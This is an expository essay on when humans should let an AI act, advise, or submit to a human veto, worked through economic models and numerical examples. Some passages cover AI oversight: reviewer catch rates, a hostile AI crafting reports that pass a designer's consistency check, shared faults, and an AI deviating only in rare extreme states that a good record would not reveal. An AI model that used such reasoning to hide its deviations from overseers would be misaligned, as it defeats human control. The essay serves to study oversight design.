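An example, again with purely illustrative numbers, shows the limit of this. Suppose the gain is 10, the loss is 100 and the initial chance of success is 80%, so a human without advice would refuse. The AI sees a score x between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good actions (with density 2x) and low for bad ones (with density 2(1 − x)).

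| AI's own gain from success | Lowest score at which the AI favours acting | Human's expected gain if the AI decides | Human's expected gain from keeping the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no bias) | 0.71 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 33 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.33 | −1.78 | 0 |

An AI's recommendations are worth following only if it values success at most about three times as highly as the human does. Past that point, a human who kept the decision refuses every time and loses nothing, while a human who delegated bears the loss from every bad action. If the AI always acts, the human who delegated loses 12 on average. Keeping the right to decide therefore insures an uninformed human against an AI that is more eager to act than expected.

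This insurance has no value if the human would have approved the action anyway. With a 95% initial chance of success, Garfagnini and colleagues' result implies that the human should follow the AI's advice however biased it is. A very biased AI approves nearly everything, but so would a human acting on the initial odds. Its rare recommendation to refuse is especially credible because it comes from an adviser that wants to act. Delegation and human approval therefore lead to the same result, and the expected gain never falls below 4.5. (All of this leaves out the babbling equilibrium, which Garfagnini and colleagues set aside as unnatural.)

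### What a human with separate information can add

The right to decide is worth more when the human has evidence that the AI lacks. Garfagnini and colleagues give an example in which the human and the AI receive separate, equally informative signals, and the AI gains 1.8 times as much from success as the human does. The two possible mistakes are equally costly for the human at the initial odds. On a scale where perfect decisions score 1 and always acting or never acting scores 0, their formulas give these results:

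| Arrangement | Human's expected score |
|---|---|
| The AI decides alone | 0.46 |
| The human decides alone | 0.50 |
| Both must agree before acting | 0.57 |
| The human decides after hearing the AI's recommendation | 0.59 |
| The human commits in advance to act on weaker signals of their own | 0.61 |

In the arrangement where the AI gives a recommendation, the human follows it when their own signal is between 0.375 and 0.875. Below 0.375, the human refuses even if the AI recommends acting, and above 0.875, the human acts even if the AI recommends refusing.

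Requiring the human and the AI to agree before acting adds a check, but it also makes the AI less careful. The AI's vote to act has no effect unless the human also votes to act, so the AI can rely on the human to stop some bad actions. In the example, it votes to act at any signal above 0.19, whereas when it only gives advice, it recommends acting at any signal above 0.25. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that, in this model, unanimous voting is always worse for the principal than advice.

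In the best arrangement in the table, the human promises in advance to act more readily than the evidence justifies. The human follows a positive recommendation at any signal above about 0.29, down from 0.375, and acts against a negative one above about 0.75, down from 0.875. The AI's advice then matters in cases where the human's own signal is weaker, so the AI raises its threshold for recommending action to 0.34. As with caps, the difficulty is that the human has to keep the promise even when their own signal is evidence against doing so.

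These gains depend on how good the human's own information is. If the AI has nearly all of the human's information, the human will rarely have a good reason to overrule it, and the right to decide again mainly protects against an AI that acts too readily.

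## When extreme situations are more likely

A dam operator who has planned a release for ordinary weather must decide how far to depart from the plan when conditions change. Most departures are small, but a rare storm may call for a very large one. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, Deimen and Szalay find that a higher likelihood of such extreme situations favours handing the decision to an expert over taking the expert's advice. The expert in their model always reads the situation correctly, so the risk of extremes comes from the world rather than from the expert's mistakes.

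### Disagreement that grows with the response

Let θ be the change in the planned release that the water conditions call for, positive for more water and negative for less. The AI knows θ and wants a change of exactly θ. The human wants to match the conditions too, but also pays for every departure from the plan, for example by stopping turbines or clearing campsites downstream. If the human changes the release by y, the loss is

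(y − θ)² + γy²,

where γ measures how costly changes are. This loss is lowest at y = aθ, where a = 1/(1 + γ). The number a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the two sides' interests are aligned. At a = 0.7, the human wants to respond 70% as strongly as the AI does.

The AI's bias is therefore (1 − a)θ. It is zero when the plan is right and grows with the size of the change. With a = 0.7 and θ measured in standard deviations, the bias is 0.3 when θ is 1 and 1.5 when θ is 5. In the earlier reservoir example, the bias was 0.1 in every state.

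The human's loss equals (y − aθ)²/a + (1 − a)θ². The human incurs the second term under any arrangement, so Deimen and Szalay compare advice with delegation using only (y − aθ)².

### More variance alone

An AI that decides for itself sets y = θ, and the human's expected loss is (1 − a)²σ², where σ² is the variance of θ. The loss from advice is also proportional to the variance, so stretching every state by the same factor leaves the choice between advice and autonomy unchanged. If every θ doubles, so do the changes that both sides want, the boundaries between the AI's messages, and the human's errors. Because the losses are squared, those from advice and autonomy both quadruple. Deimen and Szalay compare this to an oil company that adds another onshore well where drilling conditions are much the same.

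The result depends on disagreement growing in proportion to θ. If the bias is a fixed amount, more variance makes advice worse relative to delegation. Stretching the reservoir's range from 1 to 10 while the bias stays at 0.1 has the same effect as cutting the bias to 0.01 on the original range. The loss from advice then rises from about 3 times the loss from delegation to about 33 times. A human who expects more variable conditions therefore needs to know whether the AI's bias is a fixed amount or a percentage of θ.

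### Heavier tails at the same variance

Deimen and Szalay isolate the effect of the tails by holding the variance fixed and changing the shape of the distribution. They use the two-sided generalized Pareto family, whose shape parameter δ runs from −1 to 0. The distribution is uniform at −1, triangular at −1/2, and becomes the Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, as δ approaches 0. A heavier-tailed member of the family has more very small and very large values of θ and fewer in between.

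With the most informative advice, the human's expected loss is

a²(1 − a)σ² / (2 − a − 2δ).

This rises with δ, while the loss from delegation, (1 − a)²σ², does not contain δ at all. The two are equal when

δ = (2 − 3a)/(2 − 2a).

At a = 0.7 the formula gives δ = −1/6, so advice is better when δ is below −1/6 and delegation is better when δ is above it. The table shows the losses at a = 0.7 when the variance is 1. The normal distribution is outside the family, but Deimen and Szalay derive an upper bound that applies to its loss from advice.

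| Distribution of θ | Chance of a change beyond 3 standard deviations | Loss from advice | Loss from delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Triangular | 0 | 0.064 | 0.090 |
| Normal | 0.3% | at most 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Laplace | 1.4% | 0.113 | 0.090 |

Advice does much better under the uniform distribution here than in the original reservoir example, where delegation beat advice whenever advice conveyed any information. This is because the two sides now agree when the plan is right. Close to the plan, the AI has almost no reason to exaggerate, so its messages can be extremely precise.

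Within this family, the choice depends on the tails only when a is between 2/3 and 4/5. Below that range advice is better for every shape, and above it delegation is. If a is below 1/2, unrestricted delegation is worse than ignoring the AI, which gives a loss of a²σ². That holds for any distribution with a finite variance, however heavy its tails. The table leaves out the unavoidable part of the loss, which makes the relative difference between advice and delegation look larger than it is. With that part included, the human's loss in the Laplace case is about 0.46 with advice and 0.43 with delegation.

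Deimen and Szalay extend the ranking of advice beyond this family. They require that one distribution arise from the other by stretching large deviations more than small ones, and they impose a condition on how the two densities cross. Advice is then less informative under the heavier-tailed distribution if a is low enough. In the generalized Pareto family, this result holds for every a below 1.

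### Why an alarm loses its meaning

The AI's messages are precise near the plan and less precise further from it. With a uniform distribution and a = 0.7, each boundary between messages is about 3.4 times as far from zero as the one before. The last boundary is at 0.51 standard deviations, so a single message covers everything from there to the maximum of 1.73. When the human receives this message, they change the release by 0.78.

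The Laplace distribution has no maximum, yet the last boundary moves only to 0.56. The message for values above it now covers both a modest change of 0.6 and a catastrophic one of 6. The human responds to both with a change of 0.89, the largest that any report from the AI can produce.

A separate message for emergencies would not solve this. Suppose the AI could announce that θ is above 3, and the human believed it and changed the release by about 2.6, compared with about 0.83 without the announcement. An AI that sees θ = 2 wants a change of 2, which is closer to 2.6 than to 0.83, so it announces an emergency too, as does an AI that sees any θ above about 1.7. The human learns to discount the announcement, so the AI makes it in still milder conditions, until it means only that θ is above 0.56.

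In the Laplace case, advice leaves a larger error than delegation in every state beyond about 2.2 standard deviations. These states occur only 4% of the time but account for about 61% of the expected loss from advice. In the other 96%, advice is slightly better than delegation on average. Under the uniform distribution, the corresponding point would be 1.96, which is beyond the largest possible θ, so no state is extreme enough for delegation to do better.

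### Average losses and worst cases

In a 2021 version of the paper, Deimen and Szalay also compare the largest losses that can occur. Both arrangements do worst in the most extreme state. They show that the human's response to a coarse message can be even further from the ideal there than the AI's overreaction under delegation, although the AI and the human disagree most in that state.

They also find cases in which advice has the lower expected loss but the higher worst-case loss. For example, under the triangular distribution with a = 0.7, advice has an expected loss of 0.064, compared with 0.090 for delegation. In the most extreme state, however, advice loses at least 0.68 and delegation loses 0.54. A human who cares only about the average loss would choose advice, while one who wants to limit the worst case would delegate.

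In this model, the human's caution makes the disaster worse because the human stays too close to a plan made for ordinary conditions. This contradicts the common intuition that keeping humans in charge is a safeguard against disaster. The conclusion would not apply to an action that is dangerous because it does too much, such as deleting an archive.

### The Deepwater Horizon illustration

Deimen and Szalay illustrate the model with the 2010 blowout of the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. Explosions on the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 people, and about 4 million barrels of oil spilled before crews sealed the well. BP owned the drilling rights and directed the work, and it relied on subcontractors, including Transocean, which supplied the rig and its crew.

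Deepwater wells produced about 4% of the Gulf's oil in 1990 and 80% in 2009. Deimen and Szalay regard this shift as an increase in tail risk, because pressure and other conditions are more often extreme at such depths. A larger number of similar onshore wells would only have added variance.

In the model's terms, BP is the decision-maker and the subcontractors are the experts. BP's schedule and budget are the plan, and every change to the procedures causes delay, which costs money. Experts recommended significant changes, but BP used 6 centralizers instead of 16. (Centralizers keep the pipe in the middle of the well.) A national commission traced most of the failures at Macondo to management and communication. Based on the model, BP would probably have done better to let the experts decide.

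Deimen and Szalay claim only that their model illustrates some of the forces at work in the case, not that it describes the case adequately. They are right to be cautious, because BP received a specific recommendation about the number of centralizers and did not follow it, whereas advice fails in the model because the decision-maker cannot tell how extreme the situation is. The 2021 version also describes some of BP's decisions as departing from both the original plan and the experts' recommendations, which a decision-maker who errs only by staying too close to the plan would not do.

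Whether BP responded correctly also depends on whose losses count. The model treats the decision-maker's cost of changing course as a legitimate part of the objective, so a company that responds less strongly than its experts recommend is pursuing its own interests correctly. But much of the damage at Macondo fell on workers and people along the coast. If the public is the principal, BP's reluctance to accept delays is a bias, and the experts may have been better aligned than BP. A single disaster also can't show how often experts recommend costly changes that turn out to be unnecessary.

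### How much carries over to AI

An AI that monitors a dam, a power grid or a hospital ward could well be in the expert's position, working with a human who is reluctant to depart from routine. But the argument for delegating to the AI is fragile, because it depends on how the AI behaves in the few situations where nobody has much experience of it.

In the model, the human knows the AI's bias, and the bias follows the same rule in every state. Suppose that in the Laplace case, with a = 0.7, the AI behaves as expected up to 2.2 standard deviations but chooses 1.09θ instead of θ beyond that. This extra 9% in the most extreme 4% of states is enough to cancel delegation's advantage. It does no further damage under advice, because the AI was already sending its strongest message in those states. A record of good decisions in ordinary conditions would not reveal this behavior.

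The finding that heavier tails don't affect delegation depends on quadratic loss. If both sides measure loss by the fourth power of the distance from their ideal actions, the loss from delegation more than triples between the uniform and Laplace distributions, from 0.015 to 0.049. The loss from advice grows even faster, from 0.005 to 0.109. Advice therefore loses a third as much as delegation under the uniform distribution but more than twice as much under the Laplace distribution. Compared with quadratic loss, this steeper loss makes the choice between advice and delegation matter more under both distributions but doesn't change which is better.

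Deimen and Szalay compare advice only with unrestricted delegation. They argue that this suits their applications, since they know of no limits that experts have to observe when trying to prevent a catastrophe. An operator of an AI system can often set such limits. In the example with a = 0.7, the operator could let the AI choose freely up to a maximum change in either direction, with the maximum set to be right on average over the states in which it binds:

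| Distribution of θ | Largest change permitted | Loss from limited delegation | Loss from advice | Loss from unrestricted delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.93 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Laplace | 1.65 | 0.061 | 0.113 | 0.090 |

Limited delegation is better than both advice and full autonomy under either distribution, so the reversal in their ranking matters less to an operator who can enforce a limit. In the rarest states, however, limited delegation does worse than full autonomy. At θ = 5, the human would like a change of 3.5. The limit holds the AI to 1.65, an error of 1.85, while an unrestricted AI would overshoot by 1.5. A human acting on advice would do worse than either, with an error of about 2.6.

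The main results also assume that the density is log-concave, which rules out tails heavier than those of the Laplace distribution. In the 2021 version, Deimen and Szalay defend this assumption by saying that regulators would presumably ban an activity in which extreme situations were bound to occur every other day. Earthquakes, epidemics and financial crashes may have heavier tails than the assumption allows. Deimen and Szalay show that advice conveys less under such tails than under log-concave ones, if the variance is finite and a is low enough. If the variance is infinite, the expected loss from unrestricted delegation is also infinite, and the comparison no longer works.

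### An expert who chooses what to learn

Heavy tails can also favour advice if the expert chooses what to learn, as in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*. In that model, the expert's ideal action and the decision-maker's have the same variance and a positive correlation ρ. The expert can study either action as precisely as it likes, without penalty. The decision-maker sees what the expert studied but not what it found.

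Suppose both ideal actions follow a Laplace distribution with a variance of 1, and ρ is 0.8. If an AI in the expert's position has the right to decide, it learns its own ideal action exactly and takes it, and the human's expected loss is 2(1 − ρ), or 0.40. If the AI had the same information but could only advise, the human would discount its reports, and the expected loss would be about 0.47. So far this agrees with the later paper, in which heavy tails make biased advice worse than delegation.

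But an AI that can only advise can learn the human's ideal action exactly and its own only roughly. Its best estimate of its own ideal action is then also an unbiased estimate of the human's, so the human follows its recommendation in full. The human's expected loss falls to 1 − ρ, or 0.20, half the loss from delegation.

The heavier the tails, the more the AI loses by studying only its own interests and having the human discount its advice. Under the Laplace distribution, the AI does equally well either way, and Deimen and Szalay assume that it makes the choice that is better for the human. It strictly prefers that choice when the tails are heavier. If the tails were thinner, the AI could convey enough self-serving information to make studying its own ideal action worthwhile.

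The two papers disagree about delegation because they make different assumptions about where the expert's information comes from. Heavy tails are a reason to let an AI act if its knowledge is fixed and its bias is known, but a reason to keep it as an adviser if it still has to gather its information and the human can watch it do so.

The argument for advice depends on being able to observe what the expert studies. Deimen and Szalay note that advice would perform badly if the expert could study in secret, and give the example of an in-house consultant whose requests for files are easy to monitor. An AI agent's logs may show which files it opened and which sensors it queried, but not what it had already learned in training, so the argument applies at most to information that the AI collects during the task.

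An operator who controls the AI's access to data can decide what information the AI gets, rather than leaving that choice to the AI. *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2015) gives the example of a carmaker whose European division chooses the design, so headquarters has the American division focus its market research on European customers.

Heavier tails strengthen the case for this kind of control. *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) models a headquarters that cares more about the expert's interests than the decision-maker's. Under a uniform distribution, headquarters gives the expert information that serves the expert's own interests once those interests carry more than two thirds of the weight. Under a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the threshold rises to 100%, because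 advice based on such information would lose too much of its value when communicated to the decision-maker.

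## When the AI is rarely but catastrophically wrong

When the extreme event is the AI's own mistake, such as wiping a company's customer database, giving the AI more authority in extreme situations would not help. The obvious safeguard is a veto, where the AI proposes each action and a human reviewer can stop it. The veto's value depends on what share of bad proposals the reviewer stops and how much the review costs.

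### What a veto is worth

Suppose a proposed action causes a catastrophic loss L with probability p and otherwise yields a gain G. If the AI acts alone, the expected value is (1 − p)G − pL.

Now let a human review every proposal. The reviewer stops a share c of the harmful ones (the catch rate) and a share f of the good ones (the false-block rate), and each review costs d in delay. A stopped action yields nothing, so the expected value becomes (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − c)L − d. The veto is worth keeping if this is higher than the value of letting the AI act alone, which means that

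p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × G + d.

In the running example, an action gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 with probability 0.05. Suppose a reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of good actions and the delay reduces the payoff by 1. Review then avoids an expected loss of 5c, where c is the share of bad actions caught, but gives up 0.475 + 1 = 1.475 through false blocks and delay. The catch rate must therefore exceed about 30% for review to raise the expected value. A reviewer who catches every bad action raises it from 4.5 to about 8.0, while one who catches 10% lowers it to about 3.5.

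If the human accepts every bad recommendation, the catch rate is zero, so the left side is zero however large the loss is. The human still has the right to decide, but the company is as exposed as it would be under full autonomy, and it also loses time waiting for the human.

With the same gain, false-block rate and delay cost, the lowest useful catch rate varies widely:

| Chance of catastrophe | Loss | Lowest useful catch rate |
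|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 30% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | none (a perfect reviewer still costs too much) |
| 1% | 1,000 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | none |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 15% |

A severe loss justifies even a poor reviewer, as long as the reviewer catches something and the catastrophe is not too rare.

The reviewer also has to tell good proposals from harmful ones. A reviewer who stops 30% of all proposals at random has a catch rate of 30%, but also a false-block rate of 30%, and lowers the expected value by about 2.4. Even if reviewing took no time, the reviewer in the running example would have to be at least 1.9 times as likely to stop a harmful proposal as a good one to avoid lowering the expected value.

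The relevant catch rate is the share of the AI's actual harmful proposals that a reviewer catches. These proposals have already passed whatever checks the AI applies, so they probably look reasonable, and a reviewer who relies on the AI's summary may make the same mistake as the AI. A second reviewer may not help much. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of harmful proposals will together miss 9% if their errors are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same ones.

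A veto can also change what the AI proposes. Garfagnini and colleagues found that an agent votes to act more readily when someone else must agree. If this raised the share of harmful proposals from 5% to 7%, the reviewer would have to catch about 52% of them, up from 30%, to do better than the AI acting alone at the original 5% rate.

### Deciding on evidence from an AI that may be hostile

A human can make every decision and still fail to stop any of the AI's errors. *Friend or Foe* models the human as a designer who decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, treating one who does not loses 1, and not treating yields 0. The AI is either aligned or acts to cause as much harm as possible, and the designer does not know which.

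Suppose the designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment, but not which ones. The AI receives an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and it reports what share of each group needs treatment. Its report has to agree with the overall 40%, or the designer would detect the lie.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs it and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report passes the check. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

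The designer can limit the damage by restricting how many patients the AI can affect. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out only 10%. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be 45% of all patients, more than the 30% who do. The most the designer can gain or lose is then 0.1.

Singling out a larger group, up to 30%, increases the possible gain and loss equally. The choices lie on a straight line between a "distrust" point, where the AI has no influence, and a "trust" point, where the designer could gain or lose 0.3. A designer who maximizes a weighted average of the best and worst cases chooses trust if the worst case has less than half the weight, and distrust if it has more. One can read the worst case's weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

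When between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment, a hostile AI has more ways to lie, because it may be able to direct treatment to either group. At 40%, the designer has a useful third option, which *Friend or Foe* calls the hedge point. The designer singles out just under 20% of patients, so that the AI can't make a credible case for treating the rest. At this point, the designer can gain or lose about 0.2. Full trust raises the best case by another 0.2 but lowers the worst case by 0.4. Trust is therefore best when the worst case has less than a third of the weight, and the hedge point is best when it has between a third and a half.

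The designer might be able to limit the damage from a hostile AI's lies by choosing attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never rule it out. The AI then can't find a group in which nobody needs treatment. If 30% of patients need treatment, giving the AI some influence is then worthwhile until the weight on the worst case reaches about 71%, up from 50%. But the designer must know in advance how much the attributes could reveal.

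This model has no catastrophic loss, since the loss from a wrong treatment is no larger than the gain from a right one. Suppose instead that the loss is M times the gain, and that 30% of patients need treatment. The designer should then use the AI only if the weight on the worst case is below 1/(1 + M), which is about 9% when M is 10 and 1% when M is 100. Limiting the AI's influence to a share q of patients still caps the loss at qM per patient in the population, whatever the AI's objective is.

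### Delegating despite different values

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* scores an agent by how much its correct decisions gain and its incorrect ones lose, averaged over the problems it is likely to face. Most misaligned agents are not hostile, and one with the wrong values can still be worth using for some problems if it knows enough.

In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. The average is −12.50, so she leaves it closed and gets nothing. Bob can look into a different box first, which tells him one amount that Alice's box does not contain. But he values each amount by its square root, so −400 counts as −20 and 225 as 15.

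Bob opens the box if he has ruled out either −400 or 25, and on average this earns Alice about $23. The paper concludes that she should delegate even if she has to pay him $50, but she would lose about $27 on average. The scoring wrongly counts the fee as part of the loss Bob avoids by leaving the box closed, although Alice pays it either way.

Taking square roots shrinks the large loss more than the smaller gains, so the paper is wrong to credit Bob's aversion to risk with protecting Alice from that loss. After ruling out 25, Bob opens a box worth −$25 on average, which Alice would leave closed if she knew what he knew. An agent with Alice's values and Bob's information would earn her about $29. That is about $6 more than Bob earns her, and the difference comes from his willingness to risk losing $400.

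Alice might discover such a flaw by delegating repeatedly and keeping a record. The paper reports preliminary simulations in which a principal learns when to delegate in this way, but it notes that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Rare failures also take a long time to find, since an operator needs about 30,000 actions without a failure to be 95% confident that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 actions. If a single failure is ruinous, the operator has to run most of these actions in a simulation, where the AI may behave differently. *Friend or Foe* cites a proposal by Chen and colleagues to test an AI without revealing whether each task is real.

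### How small risks accumulate

A risk of ruin that seems small for one action can become large over many. If each action an AI takes has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 10,000 actions is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. It is about 90% after 1,000 actions and less than 1% after 50,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 actions, the risk per action can be at most about one in a million.

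A reviewer who catches 30% of catastrophic errors raises the chance of surviving 10,000 actions from 37% to about 50%, and one who catches 90% raises it to about 90%.

Ruin is worse than an ordinary loss because it ends all future gains. An AI that gains 10 per action and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin each time will earn about 100,000 on average before ruin. Ruin therefore means losing at least 100,000 in future earnings, even if it does no other damage. At that loss, a reviewer needs a catch rate of only about 15% to be worthwhile.

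The 37% figure holds only if the risk from each action is independent. But an AI's errors often have a common source, such as a flaw from training that every copy of the model shares. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has a fault that causes ruin in one action in 100, and that without the fault it never fails. The average risk per action is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of getting through 10,000 actions without ruin is now 99%. If the fault exists, ruin is almost certain over that many actions.

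Shared faults are more dangerous when separate failures add up to a catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI each manage one power station, and losing a few stations is bearable. If each copy independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that ten or more fail is about 1 in 9 million. With the shared fault, there is a 1% chance that about 100 fail.

A good record is also more informative about a shared fault. If the fault shows up in any kind of action, 500 actions without a failure reduce its probability from 1% to less than 0.01%. But if only a rare situation triggers it, those 500 actions are almost no evidence about it unless that situation came up during them.

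### When the expected loss has no limit

All these calculations require a figure for the largest possible loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what happens when nobody can confidently estimate it.

Weitzman considered how much present consumption a society would give up for one extra guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people. Under a common assumption he uses in his examples, halving everyone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. The answer therefore depends heavily on how likely the society is to become extremely poor.

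If the logarithm of future consumption has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. As outcomes get worse, their probability now falls only as a power of their distance from the average, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. This growth eventually outweighs the fall in probability, so the expected value is infinite however many observations there are.

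Weitzman then put a floor under consumption and tied the floor to the value society places on avoiding its own destruction. His "dismal theorem" states that the answer grows without limit as this value rises. Capping the loss therefore makes the answer finite, but the answer depends on the cap.

He gives the example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If avoiding it is worth 1,000 times consumption per person, the society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. The same formulas give 33% if the value is 100 times consumption per person, which is Weitzman's rough estimate for a single human life, and 98% if it is 10,000 times.

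The theorem matters only when the possible loss is effectively unlimited. It doesn't matter for an AI that might delete an archive, because the loss can't exceed what the archive is worth. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a few disasters that might be comparable to catastrophic climate change, although he thought climate change more worrying.

### Inaction can be catastrophic too

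Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". He pointed out that proposed remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, have bad tails of their own. If acting and not acting both have an infinite expected loss, nobody can choose between them by comparing expected losses.

A veto raises the same difficulty, because a reviewer may block a proposal that would have prevented a disaster, such as closing a gas valve. If 1% of the good proposals in the running example each averted a loss of 1,000, the average value of a good proposal would rise from 10 to 19.9, and the lowest useful catch rate would rise from 30% to 39%.

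In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) observed that the dismal theorem does not compare policies. A possible disaster should affect a choice only if the choice affects the disaster. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to asteroid policy. Similarly, a catastrophe that the reviewer would always miss adds the same amount to the expected loss with or without a veto, so it gives no reason to keep the veto.

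Nordhaus also objected to treating any loss as infinitely bad. Suppose that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If a collision counted as an infinite loss, society should pay even if the chance of one were 1 in 10^20. He suggested treating the destruction of all consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2009) had argued earlier, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet.

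In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that replacing infinity with a large number leaves the answer dependent on obscure assumptions about the tail. He recommended that analysts try many assumptions and report how the results change, and warned against "Hamlet-like paralysis". He also accepted that waiting to learn more would be an important part of the answer if mistakes were quickly reversible, but he doubted that they were for carbon dioxide.

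Nordhaus's 2010 draft includes a test of how much rare, extreme events matter to a decision. A planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings could first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then include those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the best distance levels off as rarer earthquakes are included, the planner can rely on it, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance.

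An operator can test the case for a veto by adding ever rarer and worse AI failures to the calculation. If each failure is ten times rarer than the last and causes ten times the loss, each adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. The operator may still be able to decide, because once the losses that the reviewer prevents exceed the cost of reviewing, further AI failures can't weaken the case for the veto. This reasoning fails if the reviewer might also block actions that would prevent ever larger disasters.

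### Limiting the weight of the tail

The strictest way to guard against rare catastrophes is to judge each option only by its worst outcome. This rules out the action in the running example, but it also rules out anything else with a chance of disaster, however small, and it gives no guidance when every option could end in disaster.

Conditional value at risk is a less extreme measure: the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In the running example, it is 100 if the AI acts alone and 101 − 100c with a reviewer whose catch rate is c, where the extra 1 is the loss from delay. The reviewer therefore reduces it once the catch rate exceeds 1%. At a catch rate of 30%, the expected value is almost the same with and without the reviewer, but the average loss in the worst 5% of cases falls from 100 to 71. A principal who cares about the worst cases should keep this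 reviewer, while one concerned only with expected value might not. If the reviewer catches nothing, the veto still increases the loss, because it only adds delay.

Averaging over the worst 5% multiplies the weight of any single outcome by at most 20, so a tiny chance of a finite loss can't dominate every decision. But the choice of 5% is a judgement that affects the result. Compared with doing nothing, the unreviewed action is acceptable only if the principal averages over at least the worst 55% of cases. Conditional value at risk also doesn't solve Weitzman's problem, because if the expected loss is infinite, so is the average over the worst cases.

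An operator who can't quantify how bad ruin would be can instead limit its total probability. Suppose the limit is 1% over the life of the system. An AI with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin per action could then take about 100 actions without review, or about 10,000 with a reviewer who catches 99% of the ruinous ones. The same limit should apply to a human who decides alone. A person with a 2-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin per action would reach the limit after about 50 actions.

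## The value of waiting before an irreversible action

Waiting before an irreversible action can be valuable because new information may arrive while the decision can still be changed. Economists call this quasi-option value. The time a human takes to review an AI's proposal, so far counted only as a drawback, can therefore also be a benefit. Quasi-option value can be a strong reason to wait, but it does not by itself show that a human should make the decision instead of the AI.

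### What a delay is worth

The argument for waiting comes from two papers on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits of preserving it are not yet known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners could still build the road later if they waited, but could not restore an old forest once it was destroyed. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with average values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about expected value. Economists call this reason for waiting the irreversibility effect.

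In the running example, where the action gains 10 or, with a 5% chance, loses 100, acting at once is worth 4.5. Suppose that waiting a week reduces the payoff by 1 and lets the principal learn how the action would turn out. The principal then acts only if the action would succeed, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. If the principal learns nothing during the week and acts anyway, waiting is worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The quasi-option value is the difference between 8.5 and 3.5, which is 5.

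This equals the expected loss that the information prevents, 0.05 × 100. Waiting is worthwhile here because 5 is more than the delay costs. The same calculation for other chances of failure gives:

| Chance of failure | Value of acting at once | Quasi-option value | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 0.10 | 8.99 |
| 1% | 8.90 | 1.00 | 8.90 |
| 5% | 4.50 | 5.00 | 8.50 |
| 9% | 0.10 | 9.00 | 8.10 |
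| 20% | −12.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 |
| 50% | −45.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

Quasi-option value is highest at a failure rate of about 9%, where a principal without further information is nearly indifferent between acting and refusing. Above that rate the principal would refuse, and the information is valuable because it identifies the actions that would succeed. Below 1%, acting at once is better, even though the action is just as irreversible. The net benefit of waiting can be negative, although quasi-option value never is. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that waiting is always better before an irreversible action.

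In a later paper, *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) estimate the value for a partly hypothetical case. A wild relative of maize grows in a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco, and breeders might use it to create a perennial crop. The expected future benefit is about $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. But there is some chance that preservation will prove more valuable, which gives a quasi-option value of $0.33 billion. Developing the land now is right only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by at least $0.33 billion.

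### Three related ideas

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the running example, a principal who expected to learn nothing would act at once and get 4.5. The prospect of information raises the best available result to 8.5, so the information is worth 4. The quasi-option value is 5 because it compares waiting with information to waiting without it. It is the value of information on the condition that the principal has not yet committed. Fisher and Hanemann show that this conditional value is never lower than the unconditional one.

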